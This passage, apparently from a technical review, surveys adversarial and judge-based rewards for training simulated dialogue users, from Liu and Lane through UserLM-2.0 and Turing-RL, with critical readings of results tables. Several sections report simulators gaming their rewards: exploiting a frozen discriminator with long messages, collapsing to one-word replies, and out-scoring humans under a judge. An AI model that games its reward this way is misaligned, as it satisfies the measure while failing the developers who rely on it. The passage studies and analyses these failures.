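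Some of these examples came from DSTC2, in which automatic systems answered the callers, although Liu and Lane describe the examples as the work of human agents. Others were simulated conversations with their own agent, from before its reinforcement learning. As the agent improved, its conversations looked less like the examples, so the discriminator could give a good conversation a low score. This problem is called covariate shift, in which a model's inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. Liu and Lane addressed it by assuming that users gave positive feedback in 10% or 20% of conversations, and adding those conversations to the examples. This raised the success rate, but it required some of the user feedback that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

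*Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained the discriminator first and then froze it, which gave the agent a stable target. The discriminator was trained against an auxiliary generator that turned random noise into pairs of a situation and an agent's action. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, reduced each situation from 392 yes-or-no features to 64 continuous numbers, and a smooth approximation replaced the choice among 300 actions. Gradients could then pass from the discriminator to the generator as they do with images, so this first stage didn't need policy gradients.

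In the second stage, Li and colleagues discarded the generator and added $\log D$, the logarithm of the frozen discriminator's output, to a hand-designed reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 for each turn. The added term gives the agent feedback on every action instead of only at the end. An action that the discriminator rates at 0.1 lowers the reward by an extra 2.3, about as much as two more turns.

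The human examples came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and four other subjects. A rule-based simulator played the user. The agent succeeded in 98.5% of conversations, compared with 87.0% when it had only the hand-designed reward. Even when the frozen discriminator was trained without any hotel conversations, it produced a better hotel agent than the hand-designed reward did. Agents trained with GAIL, where the discriminator keeps learning, levelled off at about 81%, which was worse than copying human conversations at the same rate.

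The agents differed in more than whether the discriminator was frozen, so these results are weaker evidence for freezing it than they seem. The agents with the frozen discriminator also received the reward for success, while the GAIL agents relied on the discriminator's score. The 98.5% came from deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from stored experience, while the GAIL agents used a policy-gradient method.

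### Filtering simulated practice

A discriminator can also select which simulated conversations the agent learns from. Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, tried this with an agent that booked cinema tickets. The agent practised partly with users and partly with a small network trained on those users' behaviour. The network predicted the user's next action, the reward and whether the conversation would end. The discriminator estimated the probability that each simulated conversation was real, and the agent learned only from those that scored between 0.45 and 0.55.

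Such a filter removes obvious fakes, but it doesn't restore the right mix of users. In the shop example, where the best discriminator's scores for the three kinds of customer are 0.42, 0.55 and 0.80, the filter would keep only customers who leave without a word. To recover the real proportions, it would have to keep each conversation with a probability proportional to $D/(1-D)$, which favours the kinds of customer that the simulator produces too rarely.

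In the main experiments, a rule-based simulator stood in for the real users. These were the agent's success rates at three points in training:

| Practice material | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users only | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| 4 simulated per real, unfiltered | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| 4 simulated per real, filtered | 74.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| 9 simulated per real, unfiltered | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
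| 9 simulated per real, filtered | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 9 simulated per real, filtered by a discriminator that never trained | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

Each figure comes from 150 test conversations, so chance can move it by about 7 points. With four simulated conversations for each real one, filtering helped a great deal at first, but the unfiltered agent was ahead by the end. With nine, only the unfiltered agent got worse as training went on, which is the best evidence for the filter. But a discriminator that Su and colleagues left untrained gave better results than the trained one at all three points, so the benefit may not have come from recognising real users. In a test with people, the filtered agent did significantly better than the others, but that test used agents from epoch 100, where the filtered agent's lead in simulation was largest.

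### Training the simulator itself

In these systems, the discriminator evaluated the agent or sorted its training data, but the simulated user did not learn from the discriminator. Keizer, Dockes and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial learning of neural user simulators for dialogue policy optimisation*, trained the simulator to fool the discriminator, continuing work that Dockes began in her Cambridge dissertation.

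Their simulator produces dialogue acts (labels for what a message does) instead of words. "I would like to find an Italian restaurant" becomes "inform food", and the program takes the value "Italian" from the simulated user's goal. In Dockes's version, an LSTM reads 30 yes-or-no features at each turn. These features record which preferences the user still has to state, which facts the user still has to ask for, what the agent has just done and whether it has misunderstood anything. A second LSTM then produces a sequence of acts from a list of 28. The discriminator, a plain network with 64 hidden units, takes the current features and the acts, and estimates the probability that a real caller chose those acts. REINFORCE uses this probability as the simulator's reward.

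During adversarial training, the simulator only responds to recorded turns from DSTC2 and never has a conversation of its own, so the discriminator can't penalise mistakes that build up over several turns. GAIL's theoretical advantage in long conversations therefore doesn't apply here, even though the reward is adversarial.

Keizer and colleagues compared six trained user simulators. Two used maximum-likelihood training, one with tuned settings and one with default settings. The other four used adversarial training, after 0, 1, 10 or 30 epochs (passes through the data) of maximum-likelihood training. A seventh simulator was agenda-based, which means it was a rule-based program that lists what the user has to say and works through the list.

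Maximum likelihood did better on the measures of similarity to the corpus. For example, the F-score, which reflects how well a simulator predicts the acts real users chose in the same situations, was about 49 for the tuned maximum-likelihood simulator and 34 for the adversarial one with a single epoch of pre-training. The adversarial simulator's choices were less predictable, with an entropy of 2.2 compared with 1.5. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to choosing evenly among nine acts and about five acts, respectively.

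Adversarial training was meant here to make simulated users' behaviour both realistic and more varied. Variety increased, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and simulated responses also rose, from 0.35 to 0.89, so at least some of the added variety did not match how real users behave.

### Training on one simulator, testing on another

Similarity to the corpus doesn't determine how useful a simulator is for training agents. Keizer and colleagues measured usefulness with policy cross-evaluation, in which they trained agents with each simulator and tested every agent with all of the simulators. This reveals agents that do well only with the simulator they were trained on.

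They trained five agents per simulator, for 40,000 conversations each, with a 25% rate of simulated misunderstandings. Success earned an agent 100 points, each turn cost 1 and each breach of manners, such as ignoring a goodbye, cost 5. They then tested each agent in 1,000 conversations with every simulator. The success rates below are averages over the five agents:

| Simulator used for training | F-score | Entropy | Tested with neural simulators | Tested with rule-based simulator | Average of the two |
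|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, tuned | 49.5 | 1.55 | 76.4% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, default | 49.7 | 1.48 | 76.1% | 63.2% | 69.6% |
| Adversarial, no pre-training | 33.6 | 2.18 | 77.4% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Adversarial, 1 epoch | 34.0 | 2.21 | 77.2% | 88.7% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial, 10 epochs | 49.3 | 1.84 | 74.5% | 56.1% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial, 30 epochs | 48.5 | 1.87 | 75.7% | 52.9% | 64.3% |
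| Rule-based | n/a | n/a | 75.1% | 96.7% | 85.9% |

Agents trained with the best adversarial simulator had a success rate of 82.9%, compared with 74.6% for those trained with the best maximum-likelihood simulator. The abstract describes this difference of 8.3 percentage points as an 8.3% higher success rate, but the relative increase is 11%.

Nearly all of this lead comes from the tests with the rule-based simulator, where it is 16 points, compared with 0.7 points with the neural simulators. The overall average gives the one rule-based simulator as much weight as the six neural ones together. If all seven counted equally, the lead would be 2.9 points. Keizer and colleagues warn that the rule-based tests may exaggerate the differences, because that simulator can get stuck in an endless loop. An agent trained with erratic users may have learned replies that avoid the loop, which would be of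 little use with people.

The adversarial simulators' lead also depends on comparing the best of four with the best of two maximum-likelihood simulators. The averages are 72.2% for the four adversarial simulators and 72.1% for the two maximum-likelihood ones. Keizer and colleagues suggest that long pre-training made the agents worse by reducing the variety of their practice. That fits the comparison among adversarial simulators, but entropy alone can't explain the results, because the maximum-likelihood simulators had even lower entropy and still produced better agents than the adversarial simulators with 10 or 30 epochs of pre-training.

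### A trial with 613 conversations

Keizer and colleagues then had crowd workers talk to agents trained with the best simulator of each type. Each worker spoke to an agent through a web page to complete a task, such as finding a moderately priced Indian restaurant and getting its address, and then filled in a short questionnaire. They collected about 200 conversations for each type of simulator.

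| Simulator used for training | Got all the information wanted | "Understood what I was saying" (1–6) | "Responses were appropriate" (1–6) | "Felt natural" (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 86.6% | 4.61 | 4.78 | 4.44 |
| Adversarial | 88.2% | 4.93 | 5.04 | 4.70 |
| Rule-based | 88.5% | 4.79 | 4.96 | 4.58 |

Agents trained with the adversarial simulator led those trained with the maximum-likelihood simulator by 16 points in the rule-based tests, but by only 1.6 points with people. Given the number of conversations, the true difference could be from about 5 points in favour of maximum likelihood to 8 in favour of adversarial training. The ratings favour the adversarial simulator more consistently. Keizer and colleagues don't report significance tests, but a rough calculation from the published spreads puts the difference in "understood what I was saying" slightly above two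 standard errors and the differences in the other two ratings slightly below. This is weak evidence that adversarial training improves on maximum likelihood. Agents trained with the rule-based simulator, which needs no discriminator, did about as well as those trained with the adversarial one.

In cross-evaluation, the small differences in the neural tests predicted the trial's outcome much better than the large differences in the rule-based tests. Simulation predicted absolute success rates less well, since people reported rates more than 10 points higher than the simulators had indicated. Keizer and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been better than simulated users at completing tasks, or may have been too generous in judging their own success.

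### Randomness, instability and one-word users

In her dissertation, Dockes considered whether the adversarial simulator made better agents only because it was trained less thoroughly than the maximum-likelihood one, and its more random behavior happened to be good practice. She trained ten agents with each of the two simulators and tested them on a rule-based simulator. Agents trained with the adversarial simulator succeeded in 85.4% of these conversations, and those trained with the maximum-likelihood one in 80.5%.

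She then repeated the experiment with a maximum-likelihood simulator trained for only one epoch, and its agents reached 82.4%. With the adversarial simulator as the user, they even did slightly better than the agents trained with it, at 72.1% compared with 71.5%. Stopping early thus recovered part of the advantage. A full test would also have varied the simulator's sampling temperature, which controls how random its choices are, but training so many agents would have taken too long.

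Dockes also found adversarial training very unstable, with the F-score jumping between epochs. Updating the networks after every 15 examples instead of every one made training steadier. Rewards for partial sequences of acts helped more, and let a simulator with no pre-training reach about the same F-score as pre-trained ones. Penalising large weights in the discriminator, a common way to keep a network from fitting its data too closely, didn't help.

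Pre-training the discriminator sometimes made the results worse. They were much worse when both networks were pre-trained for ten epochs than when only the simulator was. Dockes suggests that the discriminator had partly memorised the recordings. It would then score exact copies at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0, so small improvements in the simulator's output would not raise its score.

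Training was even harder when the simulator had to write words. In *Building a Conversational User Simulator using GANs*, Lopez Rivilla (2022) extended Dockes's design to whole messages. Without pre-training, and with one reward per message, her simulator produced long strings of random words, which the discriminator almost always identified as simulated. With rewards for partial messages, 93% of its 9,890 test messages were a single word. This rose to 99% when she replaced the discriminator with an LSTM.

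The LSTM version nevertheless scored 0.85 on BLEU-1, compared with 0.76 for the maximum-likelihood simulator. BLEU-1 measures how many of the simulator's words also occur in human replies to similar situations. A one-word answer such as "yes" does well on this measure because only one word has to match. Ten epochs of pre-training produced longer messages, but by her count, more than half of those with over four words were "thank you good bye".

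The reward itself favours this kind of mode collapse. Against a fixed discriminator, the simulator's average reward in a given situation is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,D(y)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that it sends message $y$ and $D(y)$ is the discriminator's score. The sum is largest when the simulator always sends the highest-scoring message. If "yes" scores 0.70 and "yes please, in the north" scores 0.69, maximising the reward eliminates the second. Retraining the discriminator can correct this once "yes" has become suspiciously common, but only if the simulator still produces alternatives to reinforce. Lopez Rivilla concluded that hers had settled on short messages as the least bad option it had found and was very unlikely to come across a good longer one by chance.

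She solved this by exposing the simulator to human messages directly. In one version she gave them a constant positive reward, much as Jiwei Li and colleagues had. In another she combined three training objectives, repeatedly weighting the adversarial one at 30%, similarity to human replies at 20% and maximum likelihood at 50%. She reports that these methods matched the maximum-likelihood simulator on word-overlap scores and produced more varied messages. However, much of their training signal came from the recordings rather than from the discriminator. She also ran early experiments with pre-trained language models, using GPT-2 as the simulator and RoBERTa as the discriminator.

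### The case against text GANs

Dockes describes a more general dilemma with GANs that generate text. They are often too unstable to learn much without pre-training, but extensive pre-training leaves them close to the maximum-likelihood model they started from, despite the added work and expense. Any claim that adversarial training improves on maximum likelihood therefore needs a careful comparison, and most early comparisons did not account for sampling temperature.

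A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at that setting. At $T = 0.5$ these become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the model makes fewer odd choices but repeats itself more. At $T = 2$ they become 47%, 33% and 19%, which gives more variety and more mistakes. Anyone can change the temperature without retraining the model.

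*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2020) made the comparison fairer by varying the temperature of both kinds of model and measuring quality and diversity together. A GAN may write better sentences than a maximum-likelihood model at $T = 1$ merely because it is less varied, and lowering the maximum-likelihood model's temperature also trades variety for quality. As Dockes summarises the results, the maximum-likelihood models did better. She points out that the human ratings in favour of Jiwei Li and colleagues' chatbot are open to the same objection, because Li and colleagues had not adjusted the temperature. This is also true of Keizer and colleagues' simulators, though there the adversarial model was the more random one, so the fair test would be to raise the temperature of the maximum-likelihood simulator.

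In *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Mohamed and colleagues showed that a text GAN can do without maximum-likelihood pre-training if it has rewards at every word, large batches and a regularised discriminator, one kept from fitting its training data too closely. This partly answers the complaint that text GANs only work when they are barely adversarial. But according to Dockes, the researchers claimed only to match maximum likelihood.

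The case against text GANs is weaker for user simulators in long conversations. Lowering the temperature makes each message safer, but it also changes how often each kind of user appears. In the example above, real users make a choice 60% of the time, but simulated users make it 78% of the time. Lowering the temperature also doesn't teach a simulator to recover from its own earlier mistakes. Keizer and colleagues didn't test whether adversarial training does, because their simulator trained only on recorded situations. Later projects could test this from a better starting point, because a pre-trained language model already writes fluent sentences.

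## Retraining the discriminator during reinforcement learning: UserLM-2.0

Lopez Rivilla's small network had to learn to write largely from a discriminator's scores, and it ended up sending one-word messages. UserLM-2.0, which Gul and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from an 8-billion-parameter language model that already writes fluently, so adversarial training only has to change how it behaves as a user. Gul and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed discriminator, with a language model as judge, and with no realism reward, which can be compared to see what retraining the discriminator adds.

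### From chat logs to a simulator

The real corpus is WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of people's logged conversations with ChatGPT. Gul and colleagues took its 3.2 million non-toxic conversations and removed those that were not in English, followed a template or had only one user message. They split the remaining 199,249 conversations by user so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data.

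They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 168,000 of these conversations, using the same recipe that Naous and colleagues used for UserLM-8b. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0-SFT, is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline for judging its effects.

Reinforcement learning uses another 10,000 goals. At each step, the simulator takes 64 goals and has eight conversations about each, with up to six user messages per conversation. The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. One pass through the goals takes 156 steps, or about 80,000 conversations. GRPO converts the reward $r_i$ of each conversation into an advantage

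$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards for that goal.

The discriminator is a 395-million-parameter text classifier built on ModernBERT-Large. It reads the user's messages and the goal. Gul and colleagues first train it on real conversations for 3,200 goals and on conversations that UserLM-2.0-SFT simulated for the same goals. After every 25 steps of reinforcement learning, they retrain it on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half of these conversations use goals from the latest 25 steps, and the other half are a random sample from everything earlier, including the original training set.

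Gul and colleagues hide the agent's replies from the discriminator because the agent is ChatGPT in WildChat but Qwen in the simulations, and the discriminator would tell the conversations apart by that difference in style. Every simulated conversation would then get a realism reward of zero, however well the simulator played the user, and GRPO would have no differences in realism to reinforce.

### The reward for one conversation

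The full reward combines realism, which Gul and colleagues call naturalness, with three measures of whether the simulated user does its job:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation a probability above 0.5 of being real, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of requests on a list that the user raises, as counted by a language model. Termination is +0.2 if the user ends the conversation after raising everything on the list, −0.2 if the user ends it too early, and 0 if the user never ends it. Quality is 0 if the user copies its instructions word for word, repeats one of its own messages or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Quality multiplies the rest, so any of these faults makes the whole reward 0.

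In an invented example, the simulator's goal is to plan and cook a birthday dinner for a guest with dietary restrictions. The list has four items: ask for a menu, say what the guest can't eat, ask for a shopping list and ask when to start cooking. The simulated user writes "ideas for a birthday dinner sat? 6 people", then "one of them cant have nuts or dairy", then "ok the curry. what do i need to buy", and leaves. The discriminator gives this conversation a 0.58 probability of being real. The table compares the conversation's reward with the rewards for other ways it could have gone.

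| What the simulated user does | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises three items and leaves | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.55 |
| Also asks when to start cooking, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.20 |
| Puts all four items in one polished message, then leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.20 |
| Raises all four items but sends one message twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |

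The polished message is typical of a prompted assistant, and here it gets a lower reward than the incomplete but natural conversation. But if the eight rewards for this goal have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the polished message has an advantage of +0.17, so GRPO still makes it slightly more likely.

The formula also allows the simulator to gain reward by sounding less human. Raising the fourth item and leaving at the right time adds 0.65 to the reward, so a change in style that achieves both increases the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of passing as human by less than 65 percentage points. Once the simulator passes, becoming more convincing adds no reward, because a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99.

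Gul and colleagues give the simulator only a vague summary of what the real user wanted and keep the list of items for the judge, because a simulator given the list could earn full coverage by rewording the items one by one. The simulator has to work out what a person with that aim would ask for, and conversations about the same goal can develop differently.

This works only if the list can be inferred from the summary, so Gul and colleagues had a language model remove specific details from the list. The judge can check whether the user mentioned a dietary restriction, but the list doesn't specify nuts and dairy. High coverage therefore shows that a simulated user raises the right kinds of request, but not that it can pass on the exact facts a shop would need to test its agent, such as the order number and new address in the kettle example.

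### What a fixed discriminator rewards

In early experiments, Gul and colleagues trained the discriminator once and left it unchanged. Within 75 steps, the simulator was earning the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. When they read conversations from the finished version, they found that it had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that the discriminator reliably classified as human. By then the naturalness reward was nearly the same for every conversation, so it could no longer help make the simulator more lifelike.

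This fits a standard definition of reward hacking, given in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). A measured reward is hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another while scoring lower on what the reward was supposed to measure. To detect this, a developer needs a measure of realism that the simulator was not trained against.

Gul and colleagues use three detectors for this. The strictest is a fresh discriminator trained for each finished simulator. The second, the general discriminator, is trained on the output of all the simulators in the study. The third is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passes if at least one detector scores it 50% or more. The table shows the pass rate, the average score from each detector, and validity, the share of conversations that pass and complete the task.

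| Simulator | Pass rate | Fresh discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0-SFT, before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 27.8% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 46.2% |
| No naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 20.7% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 7.8% |
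| Judge gives a score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 10.5% |
| Judge picks the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 7.0% |
| Human users | 100.0% | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 80.2% |

The version with a fixed discriminator is less natural on every measure than the version with no naturalness reward. A bad naturalness reward is thus worse than none, probably because it pushes the simulator towards whatever the evaluator gets wrong. The two judge rewards also did worse than no naturalness reward here, although *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports success with a similar one.

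The gap between 71.8% and 11.3% is too large to attribute to the choice of detectors, since all three rank the simulators in the same order. The retrained discriminator probably didn't do better just because it had more data, either. The latest 25 steps supply about 1,600 goals, so if they make up half of the training set, it contains about 3,200, the same as the original set. Nor does the gap come from how Gul and colleagues chose which version of each simulator to keep. Among versions with enough coverage, they kept the one whose message lengths and numbers of turns were closest to those in real conversations, which should have helped a simulator whose problem was writing long messages.

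Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same contrast in a different task. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its replies. A discriminator was trained to score GPT-5-Chat's replies higher than the small model's. When they froze the discriminator, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator.

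Even when training was stable, the discriminator could still tell the small model's replies from GPT-5-Chat's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method and measured the discriminator's accuracy throughout one run. On average, the discriminator ranked GPT-5-Chat's reply above the small model's 89% of the time.

### Keeping old conversations

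Retraining the discriminator only on new conversations could undo some of the benefit. If a simulator stops sending gushing farewells, they disappear from the discriminator's training data, and the discriminator may stop treating them as a sign of simulation. The simulator could then start sending them again without penalty. UserLM-2.0 reduces this risk by using older conversations for half of the discriminator's training data.

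Gul and colleagues scored conversations from each stage of *UserLM-2.0*'s training with the discriminators from every other stage. Later discriminators usually detected earlier conversations, so retraining had not erased what they had learned earlier. Conversations also usually fooled the discriminators from earlier stages, so the simulator wasn't just cycling through the same behaviors.

Gul and colleagues compare retraining with no retraining, so their results don't show how much mixing old and new data matters. Ma and colleagues tested this directly by replacing half of each batch of discriminator training data with comparisons from roughly the previous 16 steps, while keeping the amount of training the same. Average scores from language-model judges rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, and scores were higher with the mixture in all 24 combinations of model, judge and test set. Those combinations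 share many prompts and replies, so they are far from independent.

The mixture also made training steadier. With only new replies, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% at six points in one run of 748 updates, so its rewards were mostly wrong at those points. With the mixture, this happened once. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also keeps old examples, and it updates the discriminator several times per model update so that the discriminator doesn't fall behind.

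### Valid conversations and harder tasks

A simulator can produce some conversations that sound human and others that complete the task without producing many that do both. Gul and colleagues therefore count a conversation as valid only if it passes the naturalness test, has none of the three quality faults, raises at least 80% of the items and ends properly. UserLM-2.0 produces valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for SFTUser-14B, the best simulator released by other researchers, and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the prompted assistants. The estimated cost per 100 valid conversations is $0.11 for UserLM-2.0 and $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

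Most of the improvement over UserLM-2.0-SFT comes from doing the task better. Average coverage rose from 76% to 88%, the share of conversations with a proper end from 63% to 83%, and the share without quality faults from 76% to 90%. The pass rate rose by only 3.6 points, which alone would have raised validity from 27.8% to about 29%.

Validity falls steeply as the number of items on the list grows:

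| Items on the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| UserLM-2.0-SFT | 85% | 58% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| SFTUser-14B | 56% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Human users | 88% | 90% | 76% | 68% | 82% | 79% | 82% |

Every part of the measure contributes to the fall. As the number of items rises from one to seven, UserLM-2.0's coverage drops from 99% to 79%, its pass rate from 95% to 53% and its rate of proper endings from 98% to 66%. The limit of six user messages may cause part of the drop in proper endings, because it leaves less room to raise seven items and say goodbye. The human conversations had no such limit, and Gul and colleagues count all of them as properly ended.

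UserLM-2.0 is most reliable for short requests, but a simulator adds least there because developers can easily test such requests with a fixed list of questions. The main reason to simulate users is to produce long conversations in which the user reveals requirements gradually, and seven out of eight simulated conversations of this kind fail at least one of the criteria.

The measure also has faults. With one item, UserLM-2.0 scores slightly higher than the human users it is supposed to imitate. It also scores higher on quality, at 89.8% compared with 87.9%, but the model that judges quality in the test also supplied the quality reward during training. The version without a naturalness reward scores 94.0% on quality. Once a simulator passes more often than real people do, raising its score further no longer makes it more realistic.

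UserLM-2.0 also came close to human users in some behaviour that the reward didn't target directly. When it mentions an item, it has already mentioned that item earlier in the conversation 39.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for human users. Messages that only repeat earlier requests make up 33.0% of its messages and 33.3% of human users' messages. Only 4.3% of its messages raise no item, compared with 6.9% for human users and 18.6% for UserLM-2.0-SFT. It is still wordy, using a median of 59 words per item raised, compared with 34 for human users. Reinforcement learning made this slightly worse, as UserLM-2.0-SFT used 54.

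### What a fresh discriminator finds

The fresh discriminator has the same design as the one used in training, but Gul and colleagues train it on the finished simulator's conversations and don't show it the goal. They train it three times for each simulator and keep the most accurate version. On average, it gives UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9.4% probability of being real, while UserLM-2.0-SFT's get 25.3% from their own fresh discriminator, so by this measure reinforcement learning made the simulator easier to detect. Human users average 96.4% across all the fresh discriminators.

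If UserLM-2.0's fresh discriminator scores human users about as highly as the other discriminators do, the total variation distance between real and simulated users' messages is at least 0.87. For UserLM-2.0-SFT it is at least 0.71. At these distances, the theory gives almost no guarantee that an agent's results with either simulator will be close to its results with people.

Yet the pass rate rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, which is possible because a conversation needs to fool only one of the three detectors. UserLM-2.0 did worse than UserLM-2.0-SFT against the two detectors trained on WildChat and better only against Pangram, where it scored 59.2 compared with 50.7. The fresh discriminator gave UserLM-2.0 an average score of 9.4, so at most 18.8% of its conversations can have scored 50 or more. If a valid conversation had to fool that discriminator, UserLM-2.0's validity would be at most 18.8%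 instead of 46.2%, and its lead over UserLM-2.0-SFT might disappear.

Pangram's classifications also matter. Prompted assistants fail as simulated users partly because they write like assistants, and Pangram detects this. But it was not trained to recognize how WildChat's users in particular behave, so text can pass as human without resembling theirs. It is also less reliable on short texts, so Gul and colleagues join a user's messages together until they exceed 100 words. At 34 words per item, many conversations about one or two items never reach that length.

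*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human passages may have a very different error rate at 20 tokens, so a detector may flag far more human text or miss more machine text. UserLM-2.0's average Pangram score is 89 for tasks with one item and 45 for tasks with seven. Simple tasks may be easier to perform naturally, but they provide the least text to judge, so the highest scores are the weakest evidence of human-like writing.

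The low score from a fresh discriminator isn't surprising, because each new discriminator could detect the conversations that had fooled the one before. This was still true after 156 steps, so the simulator and discriminator had not reached the point in Goodfellow and colleagues' theory where the discriminator can only guess. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that retraining an evaluator alongside a model isn't enough if the two converge on a better-hidden form of exploitation. More rounds might have made UserLM-2.0 more realistic, but the published run doesn't show whether they would.

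### What the retrained discriminator contributed

The best way to judge what the naturalness reward contributed is to compare UserLM-2.0 with the version that had the same task rewards but no naturalness reward. UserLM-2.0 scores higher on all three detectors, with 9.4 against 6.6 on the fresh discriminator, 36.1 against 21.0 on the general one and 59.2 against 34.4 on Pangram. The lead on the fresh discriminator, the strictest test, is small and could be due to chance, since only one simulator was trained for each kind of reward. Together, the three results suggest that the task rewards made the simulator less natural and that the retrained discriminator prevented part of the loss.

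*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator in the same supporting role. Its model plays chords to accompany a live melody. When the model was rewarded only for harmony, it repeated a few safe chords. When it was also rewarded for fooling a discriminator that kept learning, it played more varied accompaniments that fitted the melody better, and a study with 12 expert musicians supported the result. After a warm-up, the researchers updated the discriminator only when the model's recent realism reward had passed a threshold (equivalent to a score of about 0.63), so that the discriminator wouldn't get too far ahead of the model.

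The task rewards may not have been the only cause of the loss, because removing them did not clearly make the simulator more natural. Gul and colleagues trained a version without the coverage and termination rewards, keeping the retrained discriminator and the quality check. Its pass rate was 81.2%, the highest of any simulator in the study, and its Pangram score was 78.8. But its score from its fresh discriminator was only 2.7, lower than that of the version with no naturalness reward. Removing only the termination reward had a similar result, with a pass rate of 71.0% and a discriminator score of 1.8.

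This may be because fewer than a third of the conversations in these two versions ended properly, which a discriminator could easily detect. However, the version without coverage and termination rewards kept its message lengths and turn counts close to those of real users during training. It may instead have developed some other pattern that each training discriminator learned to detect too late. Either way, retraining the discriminator was not enough by itself to keep the simulator realistic.

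In UserLM-2.0, retraining the discriminator seems to have limited the damage from training the simulator to complete its tasks. The finished simulator is much more useful than UserLM-2.0-SFT for conversations that must cover a list of requests, but it is still easy to tell from a real user, and easier than before reinforcement learning.

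## Language-model judges as the realism reward

A developer can have a large language model judge which of two replies a person wrote, and reward the simulator according to the answer. The judge stays fixed, so only the simulator needs training, whereas a discriminator must also be trained, and retrained as the simulator changes. Gul and colleagues tried a language-model judge for UserLM-2.0 and got simulators that were less natural than one with no naturalness reward. Four months earlier, Wang and colleagues had reported that a judge's reward made a simulator harder to tell from real users, using a method they named Turing-RL after the Turing test.

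### How Turing-RL scores a reply

Wang and colleagues object to rewards that compare a simulated reply with the user's real reply. A customer with a cracked kettle might ask for a refund, offer a photo or complain about the courier, but a similarity reward penalises every option except the one the customer chose. Turing-RL's judge instead assesses whether this user could have written the reply.

The judge reads the conversation so far, some of the user's earlier conversations, and two replies in random order, one real and one simulated. It gives each reply three scores from 0 to 1, for responding to something in the conversation, for having a plausible aim for this user, and for matching the user's style and length. It then deducts penalties for copying, speaking from the wrong person's position, attacking claims nobody made, and sounding like an assistant. Each penalty also runs from 0 to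 1, and the total deduction is three times their average.

Suppose a simulated reply scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, with a penalty of 0.4 for sounding like an assistant. Its total is 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. If the real reply has a total of 2.4, the simulated one is behind by 0.7, which the judge's instructions convert into a rating of 3. On this scale, 1 means that the real reply is definitely the human one, 4 means that the judge can't tell, and 7 means that the simulated reply definitely looks like the human one. The reward for a rating $s$ is

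$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A rating of 3 therefore earns 0.33 and a rating of 5 earns 0.67. A rating of 7 also earns 0.67, although it would earn 1 without the cap. Wang and colleagues added the cap because in early runs the judge rated simulated replies as substantially more human-like than actual human replies, which they took as a sign of reward hacking.

With the cap, scores of 6 and 7 get the same reward as a 5. But a score of 4 already means "can't tell", and going from 4 to 5 still raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.67, so training continues to favour replies that look slightly more human than the real ones.

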